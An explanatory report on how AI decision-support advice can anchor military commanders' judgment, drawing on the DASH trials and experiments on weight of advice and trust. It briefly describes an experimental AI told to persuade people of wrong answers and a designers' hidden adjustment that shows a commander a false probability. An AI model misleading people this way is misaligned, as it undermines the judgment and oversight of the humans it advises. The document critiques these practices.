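# Presenting AI strategic advice to commanders without anchoring their judgment

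## What do AI systems tell commanders, and what is anchoring?

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or proposes options for a human who makes the decision. In an armed force, that human is the commander, the officer who has authority over a unit or a whole theatre of war and is responsible for what happens there. Military staffs now use AI systems of this kind to sort intelligence reports, estimate what an adversary intends and draft plans, and the commander receives the output as advice. Good advice ought to change a commander's mind, but a figure or plan can also sway the commander's judgment simply because it came first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The strength of the effect may depend on the advice's wording, timing and sources, and on the alternatives presented with it.

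### How a staff advises a commander

Commanders of large forces rely on staff officers to read reports and work out plans in a fixed sequence. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* lists the seven planning steps in US joint doctrine, the common rules for operations involving more than one service: planning initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and writing the plan or order.

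The work starts with intelligence officers estimating what forces the adversary has, where they are and what they might do. In mission analysis, the staff then defines the problem: its tasks, the limits on its freedom of action, the facts it can rely on, the assumptions it has to make, the risks, and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI models on mission analysis, points out that a mistake at this step carries through into the rest of the plan.

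Planners next draft several courses of action, or candidate plans, for the commander. The tests in the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a chart of that service's version of the process, include whether the plans differ from each other and whether each addresses all the tasks. The staff then wargames each plan by playing it through against the enemy's likely responses. Afterward, the staff compares the plans against agreed criteria and recommends one, which the commander approves, amends or sends back.

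Under the doctrine, commanders "own the planning process" and take part throughout, and a discovery at a late step can reopen an earlier one. An AI estimate can therefore reach a commander when the first guidance goes out, well before anyone asks for a decision, and influence every option the staff drafts afterwards.

### Where AI enters

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews the systems on offer, most of them American, and sorts their tasks into three groups. Situational awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy forces and spotting unusual ship movements or financial transactions. Planning includes selecting targets, pairing them with weapons, and generating or criticising courses of action. Prediction includes forecasting vehicle maintenance needs, political instability and the outcome of a battle, and giving early warning of preparations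 for war.

Probasco and colleagues observe that vendors mix these tasks freely. Language models make the mixing easier, because one chat window can report enemy positions and forecast enemy intentions in the same fluent prose. A commander can check the positions with a reconnaissance flight, but nobody can check the forecast yet.

Systems also differ in how much of the work they leave to people. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force team that runs experiments on AI for battle management, describes two arrangements in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. With a human "in the loop", a person helps to build the decision. With a human "on the loop", the computer recommends, triages, prioritises and sequences, and the person makes some final decisions. In May 2026 Ohlund's team chained together AI tools to identify what is out there, match capabilities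 to it and generate courses of action. Ohlund says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the aim is to present the right commander with the best possible "menu of decisions". Choosing the options for such a menu also determines which options are left out.

### Tactical, operational and strategic advice

Suppose a neighbouring state calls up its reservists and moves armoured brigades towards the border. A tactical question is which aircraft should watch a river crossing tonight. An operational question is where to hold reserve forces over the coming month, and how to combine many separate actions to achieve an objective. A strategic question is why the neighbour is mobilising, and whether to respond with force at all. US doctrine separates the operational and strategic levels similarly. Operational planning turns national guidance into specific activities,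 while strategic planning gives the President and the Secretary of Defense options and advice.

Strategic questions are harder for both people and software, partly because there are few comparable cases. Mobilisations are rare, and each involves different leaders with different aims. Probasco and colleagues contrast forecasts of human decisions with weather forecasts, which rest on long observation, good instruments and well-understood physical laws, yet are reliable for only about a week. Even perfect records would leave some uncertainty. A thousand tosses can show that a coin is fair, but they don't help anyone predict the next toss. An adversary who has not yet decided whether to attack is similarly hard to predict.

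Feedback is also slow and often ambiguous. A poor match of weapon to target shows up within one simulated sortie, but an interpretation of the mobilisation may go untested for months. Even then, the outcome may not show whether the interpretation was right. If the commander reinforces the border and no attack follows, either the reinforcement deterred one or nobody had planned one.

Another difficulty is that competent people can defend different answers. MA-Bench gives some idea of how current models handle such problems. It contains ten invented crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve partly conflicting documents, and 1,257 expert-written requirements for the resulting briefs. The best of twenty models met 62% of the requirements. On average, the main group of models met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33%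 of those that called for an inference. Six in ten failures were omissions. The models also made errors that matter for the mobilisation case, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

These scores cannot be compared with human performance, because no planners wrote briefs of their own. Planners did grade a sample of the models' briefs, and on 26 of 190 verdicts, four of them split two against two over whether a brief had met a given requirement. A commander cannot look up the right answer to a question of this kind, and so has less basis for challenging a confident estimate.

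### What the DASH trials produced

The best-known public data on machine-generated military plans come from trials below the strategic level. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built tools in about two weeks, and serving personnel worked through simulated battles with and without the tools.

DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. Ohlund gave a much smaller ratio, sixteen-fold, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle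 management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), so the speed-up depends on whose measure one uses.

The volume of options may matter more than the speed. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. The tools ranked the solutions, often with reasons. Because nobody reads 300 options during a battle, the ranking in practice determined which ones a person was likely to consider.

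Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud. An error like that is easy to miss, because the plan looks sound to anyone who doesn't think about the weather. Still, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

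In the autumn, DASH-3 set the larger task of planning whole sequences of action, such as a long-range strike or the re-basing of aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the best machine output was 97% viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and evaluators accepted 48% of their options.

Those two percentages apply to the conditions of one experiment, not to AI and human planners in general. Ohlund described the conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97% is the result for the best of six companies' tools. By design, the participants worked outside their normal training, under time pressure and with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of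 electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under stress, while the company behind the winning tool had cleaned and reformatted all of it for its software beforehand. Part of the gap therefore reflects human memory under pressure. A machine would also have this advantage in a real headquarters, provided that someone had prepared the data equally well.

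Neither account gives the rules for scoring a plan as "viable". Judging by the factors that Ohlund lists for the machine-made plans (risk, fuel, time, the make-up of the force, routes), a viable plan is roughly one that the available forces could carry out and that breaks no tactical rule. Such a plan may still be worse than another viable plan, serve the wrong purpose, or fail once the enemy reacts, which the wargaming step is meant to test. Ten viable plans may also be ten versions of a single idea, and so fail the Marine Corps test that courses of action differ from each other. Weather entered DASH-3 only when human controllers announced its effects by hand, so the trial was at best a partial test of whether the tools had overcome the cloud problem. In the Air Force's own model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

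A viability score would reveal even less about the mobilisation. Moving two brigades to the border may be feasible and still be a disaster if the neighbour is only holding an exercise. The Air Force is now moving towards such questions. Henley's report on a later sprint, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Ohlund on giving crews ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer".

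Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a DASH-3 participant, praised the AI software, calling some of its output "80% solutions" and saying "it gave us a solid starting point to build from". A sound draft does save time, but people who start from one tend to reach a final answer close to it.

### Anchoring and related errors

Suppose the commander on the border now has a decision-support system that processes satellite images, rail traffic and radio intercepts. Its summary opens with a 70% chance that the mobilisation is a prelude to attack, followed by a recommendation to move two brigades forward. The mobilisation could also be an exercise, a bluff to win concessions, or a frightened reaction to the commander's own recent manoeuvres.

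Anchoring occurs when a value or proposal that a person sees early shifts their later judgment more than its worth as evidence justifies. A shift towards advice isn't necessarily anchoring, because it is often justified. If the system drew on intercepts the commander has never seen, a large shift towards its figure of 70% is sensible. But if it worked from the same file the commander has, the figure adds only a second reading of that file.

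The excess shows up when people get the same information in a different order. One commander might see the 70% first, then read the file and settle on 60%, while another reads the file first, then sees the 70% and settles on 40%. With only two people, the difference could be temperament, so experimenters randomly assign many people to one order or the other. They often report the result as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

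Rejecting the recommendation does not remove the anchor. Suppose that a commander with the file alone would have put the chance at 20% and sent a reconnaissance flight and a query through diplomats. Shown the system's estimate of 70%, the commander finds it alarmist, settles on 45%, and sends one brigade instead of the recommended two, which the neighbour sees arrive at the border. The headquarters log records that a human overruled the machine. Yet the machine's figure more than doubled the commander's estimate, and its proposal shifted the discussion to how many brigades to send. How often commanders overrule their systems is therefore a poor measure of how independently they judge.

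Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the file contains a credible notice of an exercise, but the system fails to weigh it. A commander who moves two brigades on the strength of the summary makes the first kind of error. The second kind can happen without a bad recommendation, as when the summary leaves out a smaller build-up on another frontier and nobody looks there. Most of the failures in MA-Bench were omissions, so the second kind deserves at least as much attention. Anchoring, by contrast, can occur when the machine's advice is sound, and also when the commander does not follow it.

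The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserved to be followed. For example, the system detects field hospitals and blood supplies moving forward with the brigades, but the commander dismisses the warning because no attack followed last month's alarm. Whether a rejection counts as aversion depends on how good the advice was at the time. The War Zone mentions a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. Without knowing how good the assistant was, we can't tell whether he was averse or prudent. The outcome doesn't settle such cases either. A 70% estimate of attack allows for no attack three times in ten, so a quiet border doesn't prove the warning wrong. Training officers to distrust every machine estimate may reduce automation bias but increase aversion.

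Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the 2025 trials, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be the final decision-maker. Rules on human oversight are meant to protect more than the final say. Human authority is meaningful when the commander could have decided otherwise and had the alternatives, evidence and time needed to judge. A commander who has the 70% figure, one worked-out plan and four minutes will probably sign that plan because there is no other to sign. The same commander, given the written case for an exercise, a second and third plan in equal detail, and an hour, may still order two brigades to move, but could have chosen something else.

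## How far does machine advice move people's judgment?

Experiments can measure how far advice moves people's judgment, but whether the shift was a mistake depends on how good the advice was compared with their own judgment, and on whether they follow good advice more than bad. Choosing a remedy also requires some idea of why people stay close to a number they have seen.

### Two explanations of anchoring

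*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring, which used an obviously worthless number. Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. They then gave their own estimates. The median was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The armed forces took an early interest in this work. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had prepared a report under the same title for the US Office of Naval Research and the Advanced Research Projects Agency.

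They attributed this to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number in front of them and move away from it but stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves. When high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median answer was 2,250. When the same numbers were in ascending order, the median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and stayed too close to the result. A commander's first impression of a mobilisation could act as an anchor in the same way, even without machine advice.

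If people stop adjusting too soon, more time, more effort or a reason to care should make them adjust further. Paying people has not had this effect, which counts against the explanation, although people who have reached a plausible number may not know whether to keep going.

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility, in which the number changes what comes to mind. According to Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger's *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias* (2000), people first test whether the starting value might be correct, and they tend to look for evidence that it is. Facts that fit the number are then easier to recall when they make their own estimate. Mussweiler and Strack reported four studies supporting this explanation in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring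 Paradigm* (1999).

On this account, an intelligence officer who reads "70% chance of attack" first thinks of reasons to expect an attack, such as the armour near the river, and thinks of the notice of an exercise later or not at all. Extra time would not help much, because the officer would spend it weighing a lopsided set of facts. It would help more to have the officer consider why 70% might be far too high, or list the evidence before seeing the figure.

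Selective accessibility is also in doubt. Later researchers failed to reproduce some of the results behind it, and some regard it as refuted. Neither explanation is well enough supported to show which remedy a headquarters should adopt, so each remedy needs its own test.

### Measuring the shift

The weight of advice has a simple formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

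Suppose a commander first puts the chance of attack at 40%, sees the system's figure of 70%, and settles on 55%. The weight given to the advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it.

The commander who overruled the machine but settled on 45% instead of 20% also moved halfway toward the machine's figure. In practice, nobody could have calculated the weight the commander gave to the advice, because the commander saw the machine's figure before recording an estimate.

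The measure also works poorly when the advice is close or equal to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 68%, the advice 70% and the final answer 60%, the weight is −4, which reflects the two-point gap between the first estimate and the advice more than strong distrust. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight can't be calculated, even though the agreement may make the commander much more confident in the answer.

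Earlier studies found that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and about 45% in one set of experiments with algorithmic advice (cited in Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, *Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026).

### How much weight does advice deserve?

Whether 0.5 is too much depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Let σh be the commander's typical error and σa the system's (strictly, the square root of the average squared error). Assume that neither leans high or low on average, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. If the final estimate gives weight w to the AI and 1 − w to the human, its average squared error is (1 − w)²σh² + w²σa². That is smallest when

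w = σh² / (σh² + σa²)

If the commander's typical error is 20 points and the system's is 10, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, and the combined estimate typically misses by about 9 points. A commander who moved only halfway toward the AI's estimate would typically miss by about 11 points, compared with 10 for simply copying the system. A high weight on the AI is therefore not in itself a bias.

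Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use the same rule to model how people combine advice, but with the errors that people believe the sources have. A wrong belief can make the combined estimate worse than the commander's own. If the commander thinks the system typically misses by 10 points when it misses by 40, giving its advice a weight of 0.8 produces a typical error of about 32 points, compared with 20 for the commander's own estimate.

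Combining two estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If each typically misses by 20 points, averaging them cuts the typical error to about 14 if the errors are independent, but only to about 19 if they have a correlation of 0.8. A commander and a system that have read the same file may well share most of their errors, and a neighbour who parks decoy tanks near the river may fool both. Their agreement is then weak evidence, though the commander may still find it convincing. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people tend to be more confident in predictions based on redundant inputs, even though independent inputs make predictions more accurate.

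When the advice is a probability, the right weight of advice can exceed 1 (full adoption), because separate pieces of evidence can reinforce each other. Suppose the chance of attack is 50% before any evidence. A human source moves the commander to 60%, and the system estimates 70% from unrelated intercepts. The odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1), so all the evidence together supports about 78%. Moving from 60% to 78% on advice of 70% is a weight of 1.8.

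### Do people follow good advice more than bad?

Over many cases, people who can judge advice will follow it more when it is right, even though nobody can know in advance which advice will turn out wrong. If they follow bad advice as readily as good, the advice is influencing them regardless of its quality.

Rosbach and colleagues measured how far AI advice moved the judgment of 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with an AI estimate beside each one. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working detector, very accurate on about half of the images and far off on the rest.

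The experts' average reliance on the AI was 0.51, with 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. These figures come from a variant of weight of advice that ignores direction, so an expert who moved away from the AI's estimate would still score above zero. A regression that accounts for direction gave similar results, with a weight of 0.44 on the AI's estimate and 0.55 on the expert's own first estimate.

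The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts still moved towards the worse advice, but that is not necessarily irrational, since even the less accurate of two estimates can cancel some of the other's error. The difference in weight may overstate how well the experts told good advice from bad, because no group judged the images twice without the AI. Experts whose first estimates were far off would probably have done better on a second look anyway, and so moved closer to a good AI estimate even if they had ignored it.

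With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Decisions did not clearly improve. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test needs. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). A commander who would move brigades only above some level of risk has the same problem, because estimates may improve on average without improving the decisions based on them.

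The harmful changes were no more common with the countdown, with 19 in each condition, but the resulting estimates missed by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it.

People are also often too reluctant to take machine advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 either-or decisions by 1,229 people, on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with their answer, people switched 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some degree, but they mostly kept their own answer.

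People would have done better by switching to the AI's answer more often. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so always switching would have scored 62% on those cases, while the rates that Berger and colleagues report work out at about 52%. If the AI had been less accurate, switching more might have made the same people do worse. Berger and colleagues therefore treat the ability to tell good advice from bad as separate from the general willingness to follow advice. Telling officers to be more sceptical of machines changes only their willingness, so whether it helps depends on how accurate the machine is.

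### Enterprise AI, personal AI and human experts

A commander may get advice from several sources, such as an official decision-support system, a commercial chatbot and an intelligence officer. Liu and Sinchaisri compared such sources in a forecasting game that 69 people played as part of a university course assignment. Acting as city managers, they forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant programme, saw a recommendation, and forecast again. A label attributed the recommendation to the city's own "enterprise" AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

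| Labelled source | Weight, all rounds pooled | Weight of advice, averaged per person |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first in one column and last in the other. The pooled figures give more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's first forecast, while the per-person averages do not. The game is poor evidence about whether people defer more to machines or to experts, because the differences between sources in the per-person averages are small enough to be chance, the margins of error around the pooled weights overlap widely, and each source came with different forecasting problems. The change in ranking is also a good reason to check how a study averaged its results before quoting its weight.

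When people saw both AI recommendations together, they gave the enterprise AI a weight of 0.37, the personal AI 0.28 and their own forecast 0.35, so the two AIs had nearly two thirds of the influence. If both AIs ran on similar models or drew on the same reports, a commander who treated them as separate advisers would count some of their errors twice.

Designers who know these weights may be tempted to display a more extreme figure than the evidence supports, so that a commander who moves only halfway toward it ends up where they want. Liu and Sinchaisri derive the best such correction mathematically. They also tested a simple version, without telling participants, in which the enterprise AI's number offset the personal AI's error. The average error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers could calculate the offset only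 because they knew the right answer, which nobody on the border knows. Even an adjustment that worked would show the commander a false probability and take over part of the decision without the commander's knowledge.

### Giving up "I don't know"

The best answer about the mobilisation may be that nobody can tell yet and the commander should wait for another reconnaissance flight. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to withhold judgment. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to an AI model, and the researchers had picked questions that it almost always got wrong.

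In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated, those figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, which also measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. When a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten, people consulted the AI less and gave more correct answers. But they still declined to answer only 2% of the time with the AI, compared with 21% without it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and people with money at stake declined to answer 7% of the time with the AI and 39% without it.

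Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, it makes sense to answer whenever the answer seems more likely right than wrong, so someone who expects a chatbot to know about films should answer. The results may therefore show misplaced trust more than a separate loss of the willingness to say "I don't know". Nobody has yet tested whether people hold back as rarely when the AI is usually right. A commander faces the same danger under either explanation, because a figure stated with confidence on the screen makes it seem that the time for waiting has passed.

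People can correct misplaced trust if they soon find out that the advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss science and logic questions with an AI model that argued for an assigned answer. The assigned answers were always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to accept the accurate assistant's advice 67% of the time and the inaccurate assistant's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

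The model was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, so these rates are probably higher than ordinary advice would produce. The effect of feedback is more relevant here, because a commander interpreting a mobilisation seldom gets feedback in time to learn from it.

### What carries over to command

The weights measured in these studies do not carry over to commanders. The participants were students, online volunteers and specialists in other fields, and most of them answered questions with a known answer, alone and within minutes. A commander has a staff, bears responsibility for lives, and often has longer to think. The effect of advice also depends on the kind of decision. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet gave away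 about as much money after talking to an AI as after talking to a person or to nobody. Donating depends partly on values, and people may not think an adviser knows better than they do about those. Deciding whether a border is worth the risk of war also depends partly on values, unlike estimating a percentage of tumour cells.

Plans are harder to study than estimates. There is no halfway point between sending two brigades and sending a diplomat, so researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for a course of action. They would have to look at which options the commander considered and whether those options resembled the machine's proposal more than they would have without the advice.

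The formula for the best weight still applies in principle, but a headquarters can use it only where it knows the typical errors. It could estimate those errors for a tool that identifies vehicles in satellite images, by checking a few hundred past identifications against the truth. It has no such record for forecasts of whether a particular government will go to war, so a commander who gives such a forecast a weight of 0.8 is guessing at the system's accuracy.

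Two of the findings are more likely to hold in a headquarters because they depend less on the subject of the question. Time pressure increased the pathologists' reliance on the AI, although experiments in other fields have given mixed results. Without feedback, people also did not learn which assistant to trust. Exercises can supply some of that feedback because their directors know what is true in the scenario. If the directors include both sound and faulty machine estimates, and officers record a view before seeing them, the staff can work out how far each kind of estimate moved the officers' views.

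## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Much of the debate about military AI assumes that soldiers will trust it too much. Shereshevsky (2026) notes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that legal and ethical scholars often expect people to approve AI recommendations without real scrutiny, though these scholars rarely have evidence of how soldiers behave. The fear draws on press reports, such as one in CIGI's *AI at War* that Israeli personnel often approved targets from a system called Lavender in under 20 seconds. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They also give an example of too little trust. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

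Most experiments with military participants have found that soldiers were reluctant to follow AI. They tended to keep their own answer, ignore the machine or prefer a human source. It is less clear whether they were wrong to do so, or whether a general estimating a neighbouring country's intentions would behave the same way.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), gave a military task to about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst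 and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with their AI background, a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was about 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% further up the scale, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to be averse to it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot strike a better balance.

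The switching rate alone can't show that participants trusted the AI too much, because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Experts who switch less may be more discerning or just more stubborn. There is some evidence that they are more discerning. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have given them 2.5. A person who is almost guessing loses little by following an adviser who may know better, so switching in this group is weak evidence of over-trust.

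Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 students to take part for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 did. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
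|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds in which it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features. The 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because their denominators include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The third row excludes those rounds and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI, and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

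The last row probably counts some cadets who agreed with the AI as having rejected good advice, so it probably doesn't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to such advice. In five easier rounds each, 236 cadets would have had AI advice in about 516 rounds in total, so the 516 rounds reported must include some in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", saw the AI recommend "enemy" and kept that answer appears to be counted as rejecting correct advice. If such cases weren't counted as rejections and about half of the advice was right, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

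This way of counting makes the more skilled group look worse. If each group's first answers were as accurate as in practice, then in 100 rounds with correct advice the cadets would have started with the wrong answer in 23 and the public in 48. The published counts imply that the cadets switched to the right answer in about 11 of those rounds and the public in about 10. The cadets would then have accepted roughly half of the corrections they needed, and the public about a fifth. These fractions are only illustrative, because first answers under time pressure may have been less accurate than in practice, but they show how groups with equal rates in the table could differ greatly in how often they accept corrections they need.

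### Did training make the difference?

The finding about wrong advice is more secure, but it doesn't establish why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI as likely reasons, but acknowledge that their design cannot prove this. The cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and they also differed from the comparison group in nationality, sex and skill at the task. After the researchers controlled for group, a person's background in AI didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

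The two groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft has not become easier and that most people still know little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater background in AI comes from tools released between the two tests. People who had seen chatbots make mistakes during those years might have been warier of the advice, with or without military training. A new civilian sample from 2025 would have helped to separate the effect of military training from that of experience with AI.

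Even if the training works, few soldiers have had it. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Participants in both studies answered before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. The experiments therefore can't measure anchoring by advice that people see first, as the commander on the border saw the system's 70% estimate. A cadet who saw the word "enemy" before looking at the aircraft might have noticed different features. Answering first may also have made people more inclined to defend their own answer, so they might follow wrong advice more often when it comes first.

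### The effect of calling a system well tested

Cadets in these experiments were told that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and that the rest were still in testing and training. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. These rates combine human and AI advisers. Kahn and colleagues elsewhere report an overall switching rate of 14% for the cadets, so the ratio between the two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine mattered much less to the cadets.

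Describing the adviser as well tested made almost no difference to the matched public, who switched in 11.7% of rounds with that description and 11.4% with the other. Across the full nine-country sample, it raised switching by less than two percentage points, mainly among people who already trusted AI in general. A good test record may therefore be least persuasive to officers who distrust AI.

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets knew, since a tested system usually deserves more trust than an untested one. In the experiment, however, the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random regardless of how the adviser was described. A staff could use the same words to make a commander rely on a system more than it deserves.

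The wording in the experiment at least named the task and the conditions. Suppose the headquarters on the border calls its system "extensively tested" because it has correctly identified vehicles in thousands of satellite images. A commander who reads this above a 70% estimate of attack may trust the estimate, even though nobody has tested the system's forecasts. The headquarters would help the commander more by stating what the testers checked, under what conditions and how often the system was right, and that the system has no record of forecasting a government's intentions.

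### Decisions to shoot or strike

Participants in the aircraft task faced no consequences for errors. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied decisions with more at stake. They replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments on the replica with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The main question, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was whether people would defer more to intelligence from AI, because it seems objective, or to intelligence from human analysts.

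Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, although that doesn't establish that they became better at spotting a bad recommendation.

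Approving fewer of the machine's strikes is a mistake only if its recommendations deserved as much trust as the officers'. A soldier who suspects that the system is less reliable has good reason to hold its recommendations to a higher standard, especially when an error could kill many civilians. The comparison with human sources also can't rule out over-trust. If people approved too many strikes from both sources, but slightly more from the humans, the result would still look like aversion to the machine. To detect over-trust, researchers have to deliberately include wrong recommendations and count how many people accept them, as Kahn and colleagues did. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

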